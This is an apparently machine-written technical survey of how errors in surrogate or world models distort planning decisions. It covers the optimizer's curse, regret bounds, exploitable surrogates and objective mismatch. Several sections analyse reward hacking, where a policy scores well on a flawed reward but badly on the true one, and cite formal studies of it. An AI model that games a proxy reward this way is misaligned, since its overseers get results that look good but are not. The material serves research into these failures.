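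We have assumed so far that the planner finds the policy with the highest prediction, but real searches often stop short of it. If the prediction for the chosen policy is at most δ below the highest one, the middle bracket is at most δ, and regret is at most 2D + δ. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves a version for decisions in many steps, with separate sums for the errors in the states that the chosen policy visits, the errors in the states that the best policy visits, and the planner's failures to take the action with the highest estimated value.

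A larger δ loosens the limit but doesn't always raise the regret. With the predictions 10, 8 and 11, a search that missed C would choose A and have no regret. A more thorough search helps only as long as higher predictions go with higher returns.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors in the estimated value of the chosen policy are harder to control than those for the best policy. The best policy depends only on the simulator, so a surrogate whose errors average zero estimates that policy's value correctly on average. But the surrogate's errors affect which policy looks best and is therefore chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the resulting bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if the estimate for every option is unbiased, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average.

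The proof that Ben-Haim gives takes one line:

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π*) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − J(π*)

The left inequality holds because π* is at least as good as π̂ in the simulator, and the right inequality holds because π̂ has the highest prediction. If the errors are unbiased, the expression on the right averages zero, so disappointment averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be independent, equally large or normally distributed for this to hold.

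Together with the regret split, this limits how much the errors can harm the decision. If the errors are unbiased, the bracket for underrating the best policy averages zero, and if the search is thorough, the middle bracket is never positive. Average regret is therefore no larger than average disappointment and can be much smaller.

In the extreme case, all N options are worth the same. Suppose their errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The disappointment is then the largest of the N errors. If F(v) is the probability that one error is below v, all N errors are below v with probability F(v)ᴺ, and numerical integration gives the average of the largest error. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page of formulas and code, gives 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100, and its approximations give about 3.2 for N = 1,000. *Calculating the expected range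 of normal samples* (2026) lists the average distance between the largest and smallest values as 3.08 for 10 values and 5.02 for 100. By symmetry, this distance is twice the average maximum.

If a surrogate's predictions of stored gas have errors with a standard deviation of 2 megatonnes, the best-looking of 100 equally good plans will store about 5 megatonnes less than predicted. The regret is still zero, because any other plan would have stored the same amount.

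The curse grows slowly with the number of candidates. Ma and Zhao, who call it the "selection tax", show that the average overestimate is at most σ√(2 ln(N+1)) if the errors average zero and large ones are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For σ = 1 this limit is 3.7 with a thousand candidates and 5.3 with a million.

Unequal errors make the problem worse because the search favours options with little data. In the one-step case that *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* uses as an illustration, the estimate for each action is the average of its past rewards, so its error shrinks with the number of trials. Suppose each action's rewards have a standard deviation of 1. One action has a mean reward of 0.5 and has been tried 100 times, while 20 others have a mean reward of 0 and have been tried once each. The highest of those 20 estimates averages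 1.87, and the planner picks one of the 20 more than 99 percent of the time. Here the curse lowers the actual return by about 0.5 per decision.

### Candidates of different value

Most sets of candidates lie between these cases, in that the plans differ in value and the surrogate's predictions are about equally uncertain for each. Hu and Tang (2026) work out the curse for this situation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite with the highest score on a small set of test questions. The small test corresponds to the surrogate, and the model's accuracy over all questions to J.

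Let the true values be normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the errors independent and normal with standard deviation e. On average, the chosen candidate's true lead over the average candidate is only s²/(s² + e²) of its apparent lead. The rest is luck. If κ is the average maximum of N standard normal values (2.51 for N = 100), then

average disappointment = κ · e²/√(s² + e²)

The average regret follows by comparing the true value of the chosen candidate with that of the best one, which lies κs above the mean on average:

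average regret = κ · [s − s²/√(s² + e²)]

The table gives both for 100 candidates and e = 1.

| Spread of true values, s | Average disappointment | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

As the candidates' true values become more different, disappointment falls steadily, while regret rises and then falls. When the candidates are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one loses little value, and when they are far apart, the planner is unlikely to choose one that is much worse than the best. Regret is highest when the true values vary about three quarters as much as the errors.

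Hu and Tang checked the model by scoring each rewrite on two separate sets of questions, one for choosing a rewrite and one for measuring true values. Across nine settings, the share of the apparent lead that was real differed from s²/(s² + e²) by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated this share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because true values are then far from normally distributed. When the choice was based on only 16 questions, 1 to 51 percent of the winner's apparent lead was real, depending on the setting.

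The curse can arise even with a single candidate if the planner adopts it only when it looks better than the current plan. Suppose a new plan is worse than the current one by one standard deviation of the error. It will still look better about 16 percent of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the new plan looks better by 0.53 on average but is worse by 1. A company that tests many such plans this way will adopt a series of apparent improvements, each of which leaves it worse off.

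### High accuracy and a bad choice

In the normal model, a high R² keeps regret small. R² is roughly 1 − e²/s², so the row with s = 10 corresponds to an R² of 0.99 and a regret of only about 1 percent of the spread in true values. Ma and Zhao prove that a high R² does not guarantee small regret in general. For any R² below 1, there is a set of candidates and a surrogate with at least that R² whose top-ranked candidate is the worst in the set.

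Their construction is simple. Take 1,000 candidates, of which half are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The surrogate is exact except for one worthless candidate, for which it predicts 1.1. The squared errors add up to 1.1² = 1.21. The true values all lie 0.5 from their mean, so their squared deviations add up to 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. This gives

R² = 1 − 1.21/250 ≈ 0.995

The mean absolute error is 0.0011. But the overrated candidate has the highest prediction, 1.1, so the planner picks it and gets 0, when any of 500 others would have given 1. The regret is 1, the largest possible, and the disappointment is 1.1.

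A high R² isn't necessary for low regret either. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 10, R² is −161. The planner still picks the better candidate, so its regret is 0, although its disappointment (predicted value minus true value) is 9.

Ma and Zhao also construct pairs of surrogates that have the same mean squared error but lead to opposite results. For example, suppose one candidate is worth 1 and the other 99 are worth 0. One surrogate is wrong by 0.2 about every candidate, in either direction. It predicts at least 0.8 for the good candidate and at most 0.2 for the others, so the planner picks the good one. A second surrogate is exact except that it predicts 2 for one worthless candidate, which the planner then picks. Both have a root mean squared error of 0.2. The second surrogate's mean absolute error is 0.02, a tenth of the first's, even though it leads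 to the bad choice.

These theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the single error is about 32 times the RMSE, which would practically never happen with normally distributed errors. If the true values and errors were both normally distributed, an R² of 0.995 would mean an average regret below 1 percent of the spread in true values. How useful a high R² is therefore depends on whether the surrogate makes a few very large overestimates. R² can't show whether it does, because it averages them with the many smaller errors, but the search will find any that are among its candidates.

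### Wide margins and correlated errors

The curse weakens when the best plan is clearly better than the others, but it becomes small only when the margin is about twice the typical error. Smith and Winkler's example has three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with independent errors of standard deviation 1. The average disappointment is 0.85 for Δ = 0, 0.54 for Δ = 1, 0.21 for Δ = 2 and 0.07 for Δ = 3, while the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33 percent to 73, 92 and 98 percent. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because a simulation mistake made those in the original article too low, such as 0.22 for Δ = 1.

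A wrong choice among these options causes a regret of at least Δ. For Δ = 1, the average regret is therefore at least 0.27, and it can't exceed the average disappointment of 0.54. For Δ = 2, the average regret is between 0.16 and 0.21. Margins this wide are plausible when an engineer compares three separate concepts, but much less likely in a search over thousands of small variations, where the best plan usually has close competitors. However, choosing a competitor that is almost as good causes little regret.

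The curse is also weaker when the candidates share errors. Ben-Haim reproduces an example in which two options are worth the same and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the higher estimate is too high by half that amount on average. If the errors are always the same, the two estimates are equal and are too high as often as they are too low, so the average error is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the higher estimate is always too high by the full amount. Positive correlation is common in practice. For instance, estimates for different ways of developing an oil field may all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

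If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and every two have correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part with standard deviation √(1−ρ). The shared part moves all predictions up or down together and cannot change the choice, so only the individual part contributes to the curse. For 100 equally good candidates, the average disappointment is 2.51 with independent errors and 0.79 with ρ = 0.9. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the shared part made up about 40 to 56 percent of the error variance, because every rewrite was compared with the same existing instruction. This alone would reduce the curse by roughly a quarter to a third.

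The surrogate that adds 5 to every plan's predicted value does no harm when the company chooses only among A, B and C, but it can when another option doesn't share the error. If the company could instead earn a certain 12 points elsewhere, it would still choose plan A for its predicted 15, receive 10, and have a regret of 2.

Correlation between errors helps less when it exists only within groups of candidates than when it extends across all of them. If 100 equally good plans fall into ten families, and errors are identical within each family but independent between families, the search effectively chooses among ten candidates, and the average disappointment is 1.54. But the whole winning family is overrated, so the plans with the next-highest predictions share the same error, and trying them in turn will not help.

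The wing designs in *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) come close to this case. The simulator takes about 30 processor-core hours on average to compute the airflow around a wing and return its ratio of lift to drag, while the surrogate takes about a second. One search method evaluated 4,096 designs on the surrogate and then ran the 32 with the highest predictions in the simulator. Yang and colleagues repeated this ten times at each of three loads. None of these top designs received a valid score at the low load, and only 26 percent did at the medium load and 37 percent at the high load.

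Most failures in the study occurred before the airflow calculation began, when the software could not build a usable grid around the wing. These failures don't prove that the wings are physically impossible, but the planner can't use a design without a score. The surrogate did not predict the failures because its training data contained only simulations that had finished. Still, in the searches that found at least one design with a score, the best design averaged 33.2 at the medium load and 32.1 at the high load, as good as those from any optimiser in the comparison.

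Yang and colleagues attribute the surrogate's optimism to the optimizer's curse, which fits the direction of the errors. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the curse in its pure form assumes errors that average zero, and a surrogate that never predicts a failure is biased even before any design is selected. A variant of the method chose its 32 designs one at a time from the 64 that the surrogate rated best, using the simulator's earlier results to decide which to try next. It did no better, with 27 and 35 percent of its designs receiving a score at the medium and high loads, and again none at the low load. The simulator's results could change the order in which the variant tried designs, but could not add new ones to the surrogate's pool.

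## Whether an inaccurate surrogate can rank plans correctly

To choose the best plan, a planner only needs the plans in the right order. A surrogate that adds 5 points to every plan's score has a large error but keeps the order, so it causes no regret. This suggests that a surrogate is harmless, even if it is inaccurate, as long as it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. For this reason, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, recommend that developers report agreement on policy rankings.

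Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the ranking of two actions. But a surrogate that puts all the probability on the wrong states can still give every policy its exact value, for instance if two states are equally good and the surrogate always predicts the wrong one. In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) give an example in which two surrogates rank three insulin plans for diabetes. The surrogate with the smaller error ranks the best plan last, and the one with the larger error ranks it first.

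For two policies π and μ, the error in the predicted lead is the difference between their value gaps:

[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] − [J(μ) − Ĵ(μ)]

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, show that how much of a shared error cancels between two policies depends on how much the states they visit overlap. Suppose γ = 0.99, the transitions are exact, and the surrogate's reward is 0.02 too high in some states and exact in the others. Each estimated return can then be up to 2 points too high. But if the two policies differ in only 5 percent of their discounted visits, the predicted difference between their returns is wrong by at most 0.1 points.

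### Exploitable surrogates

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, turn the standard of correct order into a definition. The simulator and the surrogate share the same rewards but differ in their transitions. They are *exploitable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

One such reversal is enough, and it occurs with the two well sites if the surrogate gives the fault a 0.3 probability of leaking instead of 0.4. The eastern site ranks higher under the simulator, by 8.13 to 7.60, but the western site ranks higher under the surrogate, by 8.41 to 8.13.

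Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that nearly every imperfect surrogate is exploitable if the set of policies is rich enough. The theorem has three conditions besides a finite number of states and actions:

- The set must contain some policy together with every policy that results from slightly changing its action probabilities. Policies may therefore choose actions at random.
- Neither model may be *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return. A trivial surrogate can't reverse any pair, but it is useless for choosing.
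- The two models must not be *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all the policies identically, ties included.

The condition on the set is easy to meet. It holds for the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, the set of all policies whose return is within a given margin of the best, and even the set of policies that almost always take the same action in each state. Discarding poor or highly random policies therefore does not remove all reversals.

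### Why a reversal must exist

Plans A, B and C from the earlier example are worth 10, 8 and 2 in the simulator. A surrogate that predicts 10, 9 and 2 ranks them correctly, but it can misrank policies that choose among them at random. A policy that picks A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2 is worth 8.4 in both models, which is more than B is worth in the simulator but less than the surrogate predicts for B. With A and C fixed at 10 and 2, only a prediction of exactly 8 for B would avoid every such reversal. Equivalence is therefore a very strict condition when random policies are available, and a trained network will hardly ever meet it by luck.

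The general proof is based on how J and Ĵ change when the action probabilities change slightly. At each policy, J and Ĵ each have a gradient, which points in the direction of fastest increase.

If the gradients point in different directions, including exactly opposite ones, some small change raises J and lowers Ĵ. In the example, the planner can take one percentage point of probability from B and give 0.8 of a point to A and 0.2 to C. This raises J by 0.004 and lowers Ĵ by 0.006, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair.

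The only exception is when the gradients of J and Ĵ point the same way throughout the region. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the two models then rank all policies identically, even outside the region, which contradicts the condition that they are not equivalent. This step relies on J and Ĵ each being a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, which holds because a policy's value is the solution to a set of linear equations. If the gradients of two such functions are parallel in a small region, they are parallel everywhere.

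### The difference from reward hacking

The theorem closely resembles an older one about *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on a flawed reward function but badly on the intended one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that hackability is unavoidable on the same kinds of policy sets, with the same exceptions.

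The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum, over all combinations of state and action, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. A wrong reward function changes the rewards but not the visits, so the returns under the true and wrong reward functions are both linear functions of the same visit counts. Two linear functions that never disagree over a whole region must rank everything in it alike.

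A wrong surrogate has the same rewards as the simulator, but a policy's visit counts differ between the two, so its two returns are no longer linear functions of the same quantities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore work with the action probabilities, which are the same in both models, but the returns aren't linear in these. For example, at γ = 0.99, a policy that leaves the only rewarding state with probability 0, 1 or 2 percent per step, and never goes back, has a return of 100, 50.3 or 33.6. This nonlinearity is why the new proof needs the ratios of polynomials. The proof also covers wrong reward functions, so the older theorem follows as a special case.

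The old argument does carry over if policies can have memory. Such a policy can toss a coin at the start and follow one of two other policies for the whole run. In any model, its expected return is the average of theirs, which restores the linearity.

For every reversal due to a wrong surrogate, some wrong reward function produces the same reversal in the simulator, but the converse is false. For example, if one policy always takes the only rewarded action and another never does, a wrong reward function can reverse their order but a transition error cannot.

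### From a reversal to an actual loss

The theorem implies that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it. Skalse and colleagues say the same of their own result, writing that being hackable is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure, and trained each policy for 500 more steps on a fixed surrogate. The share of reversals was 30 percent for the cheetah and 20 percent for the walker, although the same surrogates had been good at ranking policies trained in the simulator. In one case the return in the simulator fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while the predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9.

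So the planner does run into reversals, at least in this small sample. But the predicted returns also fell on average, though by less than the returns in the simulator. Most of the harm came from updates whose damage the surrogate underestimated, rather than from policies it predicted would be better.

A reversal also causes no regret if the same policy is best in both models. The surrogate that predicts 9 for plan B is exploitable, but a thorough search on it still picks A, so there is no regret. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, at least one best policy is deterministic, so the planner can ignore the mixtures that caused the reversal. Regret requires a reversal or a tie, because the chosen policy must be worse than the best one in the simulator but at least as good in the surrogate. Exploitability is therefore almost necessary for regret, but far from sufficient.

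Background planning is more vulnerable to surrogate errors than this suggests, because it often improves a random policy in small steps. Moving from the mixture of A and C to plan B raises the predicted return from 8.4 to 9 but lowers the actual return from 8.4 to 8. If training stops there, the company is worse off than before, even though further training would have led to A.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the order-based definition of reward hacking as too restrictive. They start from a base policy, such as the one in use, and require the flawed reward to correlate with the true one on the states and actions that policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the flawed reward then leads to a lower true return than the base policy. Applied to surrogates, the test is whether the new plan beats the old one in the simulator. A company that moves injection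 from the eastern site to the western one fails this test, while a company that switches from plan B to plan A passes. This standard is more useful for deciding whether to adopt a plan because it ignores reversals among policies that nobody would use.

A remaining objection is that a reversal may be tiny, like the difference of a few thousandths in the gradient argument. Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept this objection and relax their definition.

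### The safe horizon

A simulator and a surrogate are *ε-exploitable* if they rank two policies in opposite orders and the gap in return between the policies is more than a tolerance ε in both models. At the well sites the gaps are 0.53 points in the simulator and 0.28 in the surrogate, so the two models are ε-exploitable for any ε below 0.28.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the surrogate misplaces in any one prediction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that no policy set is ε-exploitable if the effective horizon h = 1/(1−γ) is no longer than the *safe horizon*

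H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The proof is short. Suppose the simulator puts π ahead of π′ by more than ε, and the surrogate puts π′ ahead by more than ε. Adding the two leads and regrouping gives

[J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)] > 2ε

At least one of the two policies must then have a value gap larger than ε. But by Lobel and Parr's tight simulation lemma, no value gap exceeds h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ). Setting this limit equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

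With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = ½ · (2 + 20) = 11 steps, or γ ≈ 0.91. The table gives the safe horizon in steps for other values.

| Probability misplaced per step, δ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 11 | 25.4 |
| 0.1% | 10.6 | 32.6 | 73.7 |
| 0.01% | 32.2 | 101 | 226.6 |

If the tolerance is a fixed amount of return, a surrogate has to be about a hundred times as accurate to allow a horizon ten times as long. But the same loss matters less over a long horizon, where returns are larger. If the tolerance is 1 percent of the largest possible return, the safe horizon is about 1 + 0.01/δ steps, where δ is the fraction of probability the surrogate misplaces. That is 2 steps when the surrogate misplaces 1 percent of the probability, and about 100 steps when it misplaces 0.01 percent.

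A variant of Lobel and Parr's two-state example shows that the theorem cannot allow a longer horizon. In the simulator, one action always stays in the rewarding state, while the other leaves it for good with probability 0.01. The surrogate has the two actions swapped, so it is 99 percent right at every step. At h = 11, the policies that always take one action earn 11 and 10 points in the simulator, but 10 and 11 in the surrogate. At h = 100, the values are 100 and 50.3, again swapped in the surrogate, so the planner loses about half the return.

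Most surrogates do much less harm than this. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the limit with the actual reversals in a three-state problem with γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. One surrogate misplaced up to 81 percent of the probability but was ε-exploitable only up to 0.66 points, against a limit of 8.79. Another misplaced less, 64 percent, but was ε-exploitable up to 4.35 points. A third misplaced 14 percent and caused no reversals. The problem is very small and the policies varied in only one number, so these figures show only that δ is a poor guide to the size of the reversals.

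A surrogate can be safe from ε-exploitation and still lead to regret above ε. Suppose it predicts 5 for a plan worth 10 and 5.01 for a plan worth nothing. The planner picks the worthless plan, and its regret is 10. But the predictions differ by only 0.01, so the reversal doesn't count as ε-exploitation when ε is 0.1. The safe horizon gives a stronger guarantee, because every value gap within it is at most ε, so regret is at most 2ε.

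For deterministic surrogates of continuous processes, δ is close to 1, and the theorem's safe horizon shrinks to about 1 + ε steps. The theorem also assumes that the planner uses the same discount factor as the person who judges the result. A planner that shortens its horizon to stay safe may ignore real consequences. At the well sites, a planner that looked only one decade ahead would drill in the west, because the leak comes in the third decade. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers planning with a shorter horizon than the one used to judge the result, and restates a bound that Jiang and others proved in 2015. In that setting, intermediate planning horizons work best, and the best horizon grows as the surrogate becomes more accurate.

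### Finite sets of policies

Many planners compare a finite list of plans. The proof that reversals are unavoidable doesn't apply to them, because a finite list contains no region of neighbouring policies. The surrogate that predicts 10, 9 and 2 is harmless if A, B and C are the only options.

Skalse and colleagues prove that reward functions allow a harmless simplification of this kind, in the sense that for nearly any finite set of policies, some flawed reward function ranks them differently from the true one without reversing any pair. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point. A reward that counts only two of the rooms creates ties but no reversals. A reward that counts only the attic creates a reversal, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more under the true reward. The proof gradually changes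 the true reward until two policies are about to swap places. They must tie before they swap, and the reward function at the tie is the one required. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a small missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

They also show that the guarantee fails for surrogates. In their counterexample, one policy earns a point at every step, another never earns any, and a third earns points in only one of two states. The third always scores between the other two, whatever the transitions are. Every surrogate therefore ranks the three policies as the simulator does, so none can rank them differently without reversing a pair. The guarantee fails here because no surrogate can misrank the policies, so the counterexample is not evidence that finite sets are usually exploitable. Nobody has yet found general conditions on a task and a finite set under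 which a surrogate can rank policies differently without reversing any, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that simple ones exist.

A planner with a particular list of policies can still use the margins between their surrogate scores. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) proves that the surrogate ranks any two policies correctly, not just the best one and its rivals, if their scores differ by more than twice the largest value gap. With γ = 0.9 and 0.1 percent of the probability misplaced, a difference of more than 0.18 points out of 10 is enough. At most 56 policies can all be that far apart on a 10-point scale, but a problem with 20 states and 2 actions already has more than a million deterministic policies. The rule therefore can't certify the complete ranking of a large set, but it does show that reversals can only occur between policies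 that score within 0.18 points of each other.

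## Which prediction errors change the decision

Whether prediction errors change the decision depends on which quantities are wrong and whether the errors favour one plan over another. A planner rarely uses everything a surrogate predicts. A reservoir surrogate may output pressure, temperature and gas saturation in thousands of cells, but the score of a well site depends only on how much gas stays trapped and how much leaks. If the predicted temperatures are 5 degrees too high and nothing else changes, the company still drills in the east, but if the predicted leak is 0.4 megatonnes too low, as in the earlier example, it drills in the west.

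### Objective mismatch

Training fits a surrogate's predictions to all the states in the data, usually without using the reward. The planner then uses the surrogate to search for the actions with the highest reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 surrogates of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a running cheetah. For each surrogate, they compared the reward that a planner earned with the likelihood, which is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the next states in a dataset.

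For the cart, the correlation between likelihood and reward was 0.59 on data from expert runs, 0.34 on data from the planner's own runs, and −0.06 on a grid covering the whole range of states. This order is plausible because expert data consist mostly of states that a good plan visits, while a grid gives the same weight to states that no good plan enters. For the cheetah, the corresponding correlations were 0.07, 0.46 and 0.19, which don't follow this order.

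Lambert and colleagues also took a cart surrogate with which the planner earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. A surrogate with a high likelihood can therefore still lead to poor decisions, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such surrogates, because these changes were found by a deliberate search.

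### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a surrogate has to get right for planning. They start from the value equation behind the simulation lemma and replace the value of the next state with any function v that assigns a number to each state. For a given policy, this gives

R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) v(s′)

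The surrogate and the simulator are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this expression is the same in both for every state and for every policy and function in those sets. The surrogate's transition probabilities can be wrong as long as the average of v over the next states is right.

Suppose a function v assigns the values 0, 5 and 10 to three possible next states. The simulator always moves to the second state, while the surrogate moves to the first or the third with equal probability. The surrogate never predicts the correct state, but the average of v is 5 in both models. The averages differ for a second function that assigns 0, 0 and 10 to the same states, with 0 in the simulator and 5 in the surrogate.

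Each new policy or function can therefore rule out some surrogates. With 20 states and 2 actions, a transition model has 760 free parameters. Grimm and colleagues derive an upper limit on how many remain free. If the policies cover both actions and the rewards are exact, this limit falls by 40 with each independent function, and twenty such functions leave only the simulator. The definition is useful because planning requires far fewer functions than that. Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood training can fail to find a value-equivalent surrogate even when the network is large enough to represent one.

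In a sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues require only that the surrogate give every policy its exact value from every state. All value gaps are then zero, so the best policy in the surrogate is also the best in the simulator. The surrogate can be wrong about anything that never affects value, such as the background of an image. The guarantee still holds if the values are exact only for deterministic policies, but they must be exact for all of these, because any one could be the only optimal policy.

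Few real surrogates will meet this standard exactly, and checking it would require simulator values that the planner lacks. The standard is mainly useful as a guide to what accuracy should mean. Yu and colleagues conclude from it that a surrogate's accuracy is well defined only for a stated set of policies and values. In their survey, they find that researchers working on video-generating surrogates have recently run into objective mismatch again, but have mostly ignored the tools that earlier researchers developed to address it.

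### Moving noise between variables

To isolate the effect of where errors fall, an experimenter has to move them while keeping their total size fixed. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) did this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using an 8-by-8 grid world. An agent must pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 moves. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the decision: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which do not affect the task, are a colour, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two moving objects.

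Seven of the study's 55 surrogates are neural networks. The other 48 are copies of the simulator that add random noise to every predicted state, with eight noise levels for the relevant variables and six for the irrelevant ones. When using these copies, the planner searched four moves ahead and replanned after every move. *Total error* is the mean squared error over all twelve variables in ten-step rollouts. *Decision-relevant prediction error* is the same average over the six relevant variables, each weighted by its effect on the value. The table shows five of the noisy copies.

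| Noise on relevant variables | Noise on irrelevant variables | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.235 | 37% |

The surrogates with total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 differ by less than 1 percent in error but by 60 percentage points in success rate. The surrogate with a total error of 1.864 has more than 13 times the error of the one with 0.138, yet planning with it succeeds far more often. Even the noise-free copy has some error, because one of the objects jumps to a random place at every step.

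Across all 55 surrogates, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error. A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from 1, when they are identical, to −1, when they are opposite. Among the 48 noisy copies alone, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

Small errors in relevant variables were harmless too. Success stayed at 97 percent up to a noise level of 0.1 cells per step, then fell to 85 percent at 0.2 and 46 percent at 0.3. The planner rounds positions to whole cells, so an error matters only if it moves a coordinate into the wrong cell. Over four steps, noise of 0.1 cells per step grows to about 0.2 cells, which puts a coordinate in the wrong cell about 1 percent of the time. Noise of 0.35 cells per step grows to 0.7 cells, which puts a coordinate in the wrong cell almost half the time.

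The relevant variables depend on the task. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a surrogate with noise on the colour and one with equally strong noise on the flipping bit. The surrogate with the noisy colour had the smaller total error (0.310 against 0.333), and both led to 97 percent success in the original task. In a second task in the same world, the colour determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a trap. Success in this task fell to 82 percent with the noisy colour and stayed at 97 percent with the noisy bit.

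These results are cleaner than an engineer can expect in practice. The experimenters built the world, so they knew which variables were relevant. They also gave the planner a table of exact values indexed only by those variables, so noise on the others could not affect its choice. The informative result is that total error predicts success poorly when the errors can fall on any variable.

Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate each variable's relevance from data, but the estimates put 39 to 42 percent of the weight on irrelevant variables. The resulting error measure had a rank correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error. Mistakes in a hand-made list of relevant variables can also make the measure less reliable. Adding only colour to the six relevant variables weakened the correlation among the noisy copies from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did no harm,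 but only because the noise affected all six alike.

Neither measure could rank the seven neural networks. Both had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, when it should have been negative. Planning with the network that had the smallest relevant error, 0.011, reached the goal in only 4 percent of runs. That network had been trained without the irrelevant variables, and its rollouts drifted away from the training data. Another network, which was not among the 55, had small average errors in every variable but never learned that stepping on the key means carrying it. Planning with it never reached the goal. Relevance therefore has to cover particular events as well as variables, and an average over many steps can hide an error in the one step that decides the outcome.

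### One-step accuracy in visual planners

Nobody can simply list the relevant variables for a robot that plans from camera images. The surrogate compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how the robot's actions will change this state. The planner receives an image of the goal and looks for the action sequence whose predicted final latent state is closest to that of the goal image.

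In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) tested whether better next-step predictions lead to better plans in such a system. They trained existing surrogates for five more epochs (passes through the training data) and used a separate network to convert the predictions into physical units. In PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target position, the first epoch cut the one-step error by 32 percent and raised the success rate from 90.0 to 94.4 percent. The next four epochs cut the error by a further 11 percent but raised the success rate only to 94.7 percent. Across the 15 checkpoints, one per epoch in each of three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

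This near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the evaluations could have missed a small, steady benefit. If success had kept rising at the first epoch's rate, a further error reduction of 11 percent would have added only about 1.5 points. Each evaluation used 50 test cases, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't resolve differences below about 4 to 7 points. They averaged three evaluations per checkpoint, which reduces the noise but may not reveal so small a gain. A ceiling on success is a less likely explanation for the flat result, because success also stopped rising where there was still room to improve. For starting positions that were rare in the training data, it was 80 percent before the extra training, 89 percent after one epoch and 88 percent after five.

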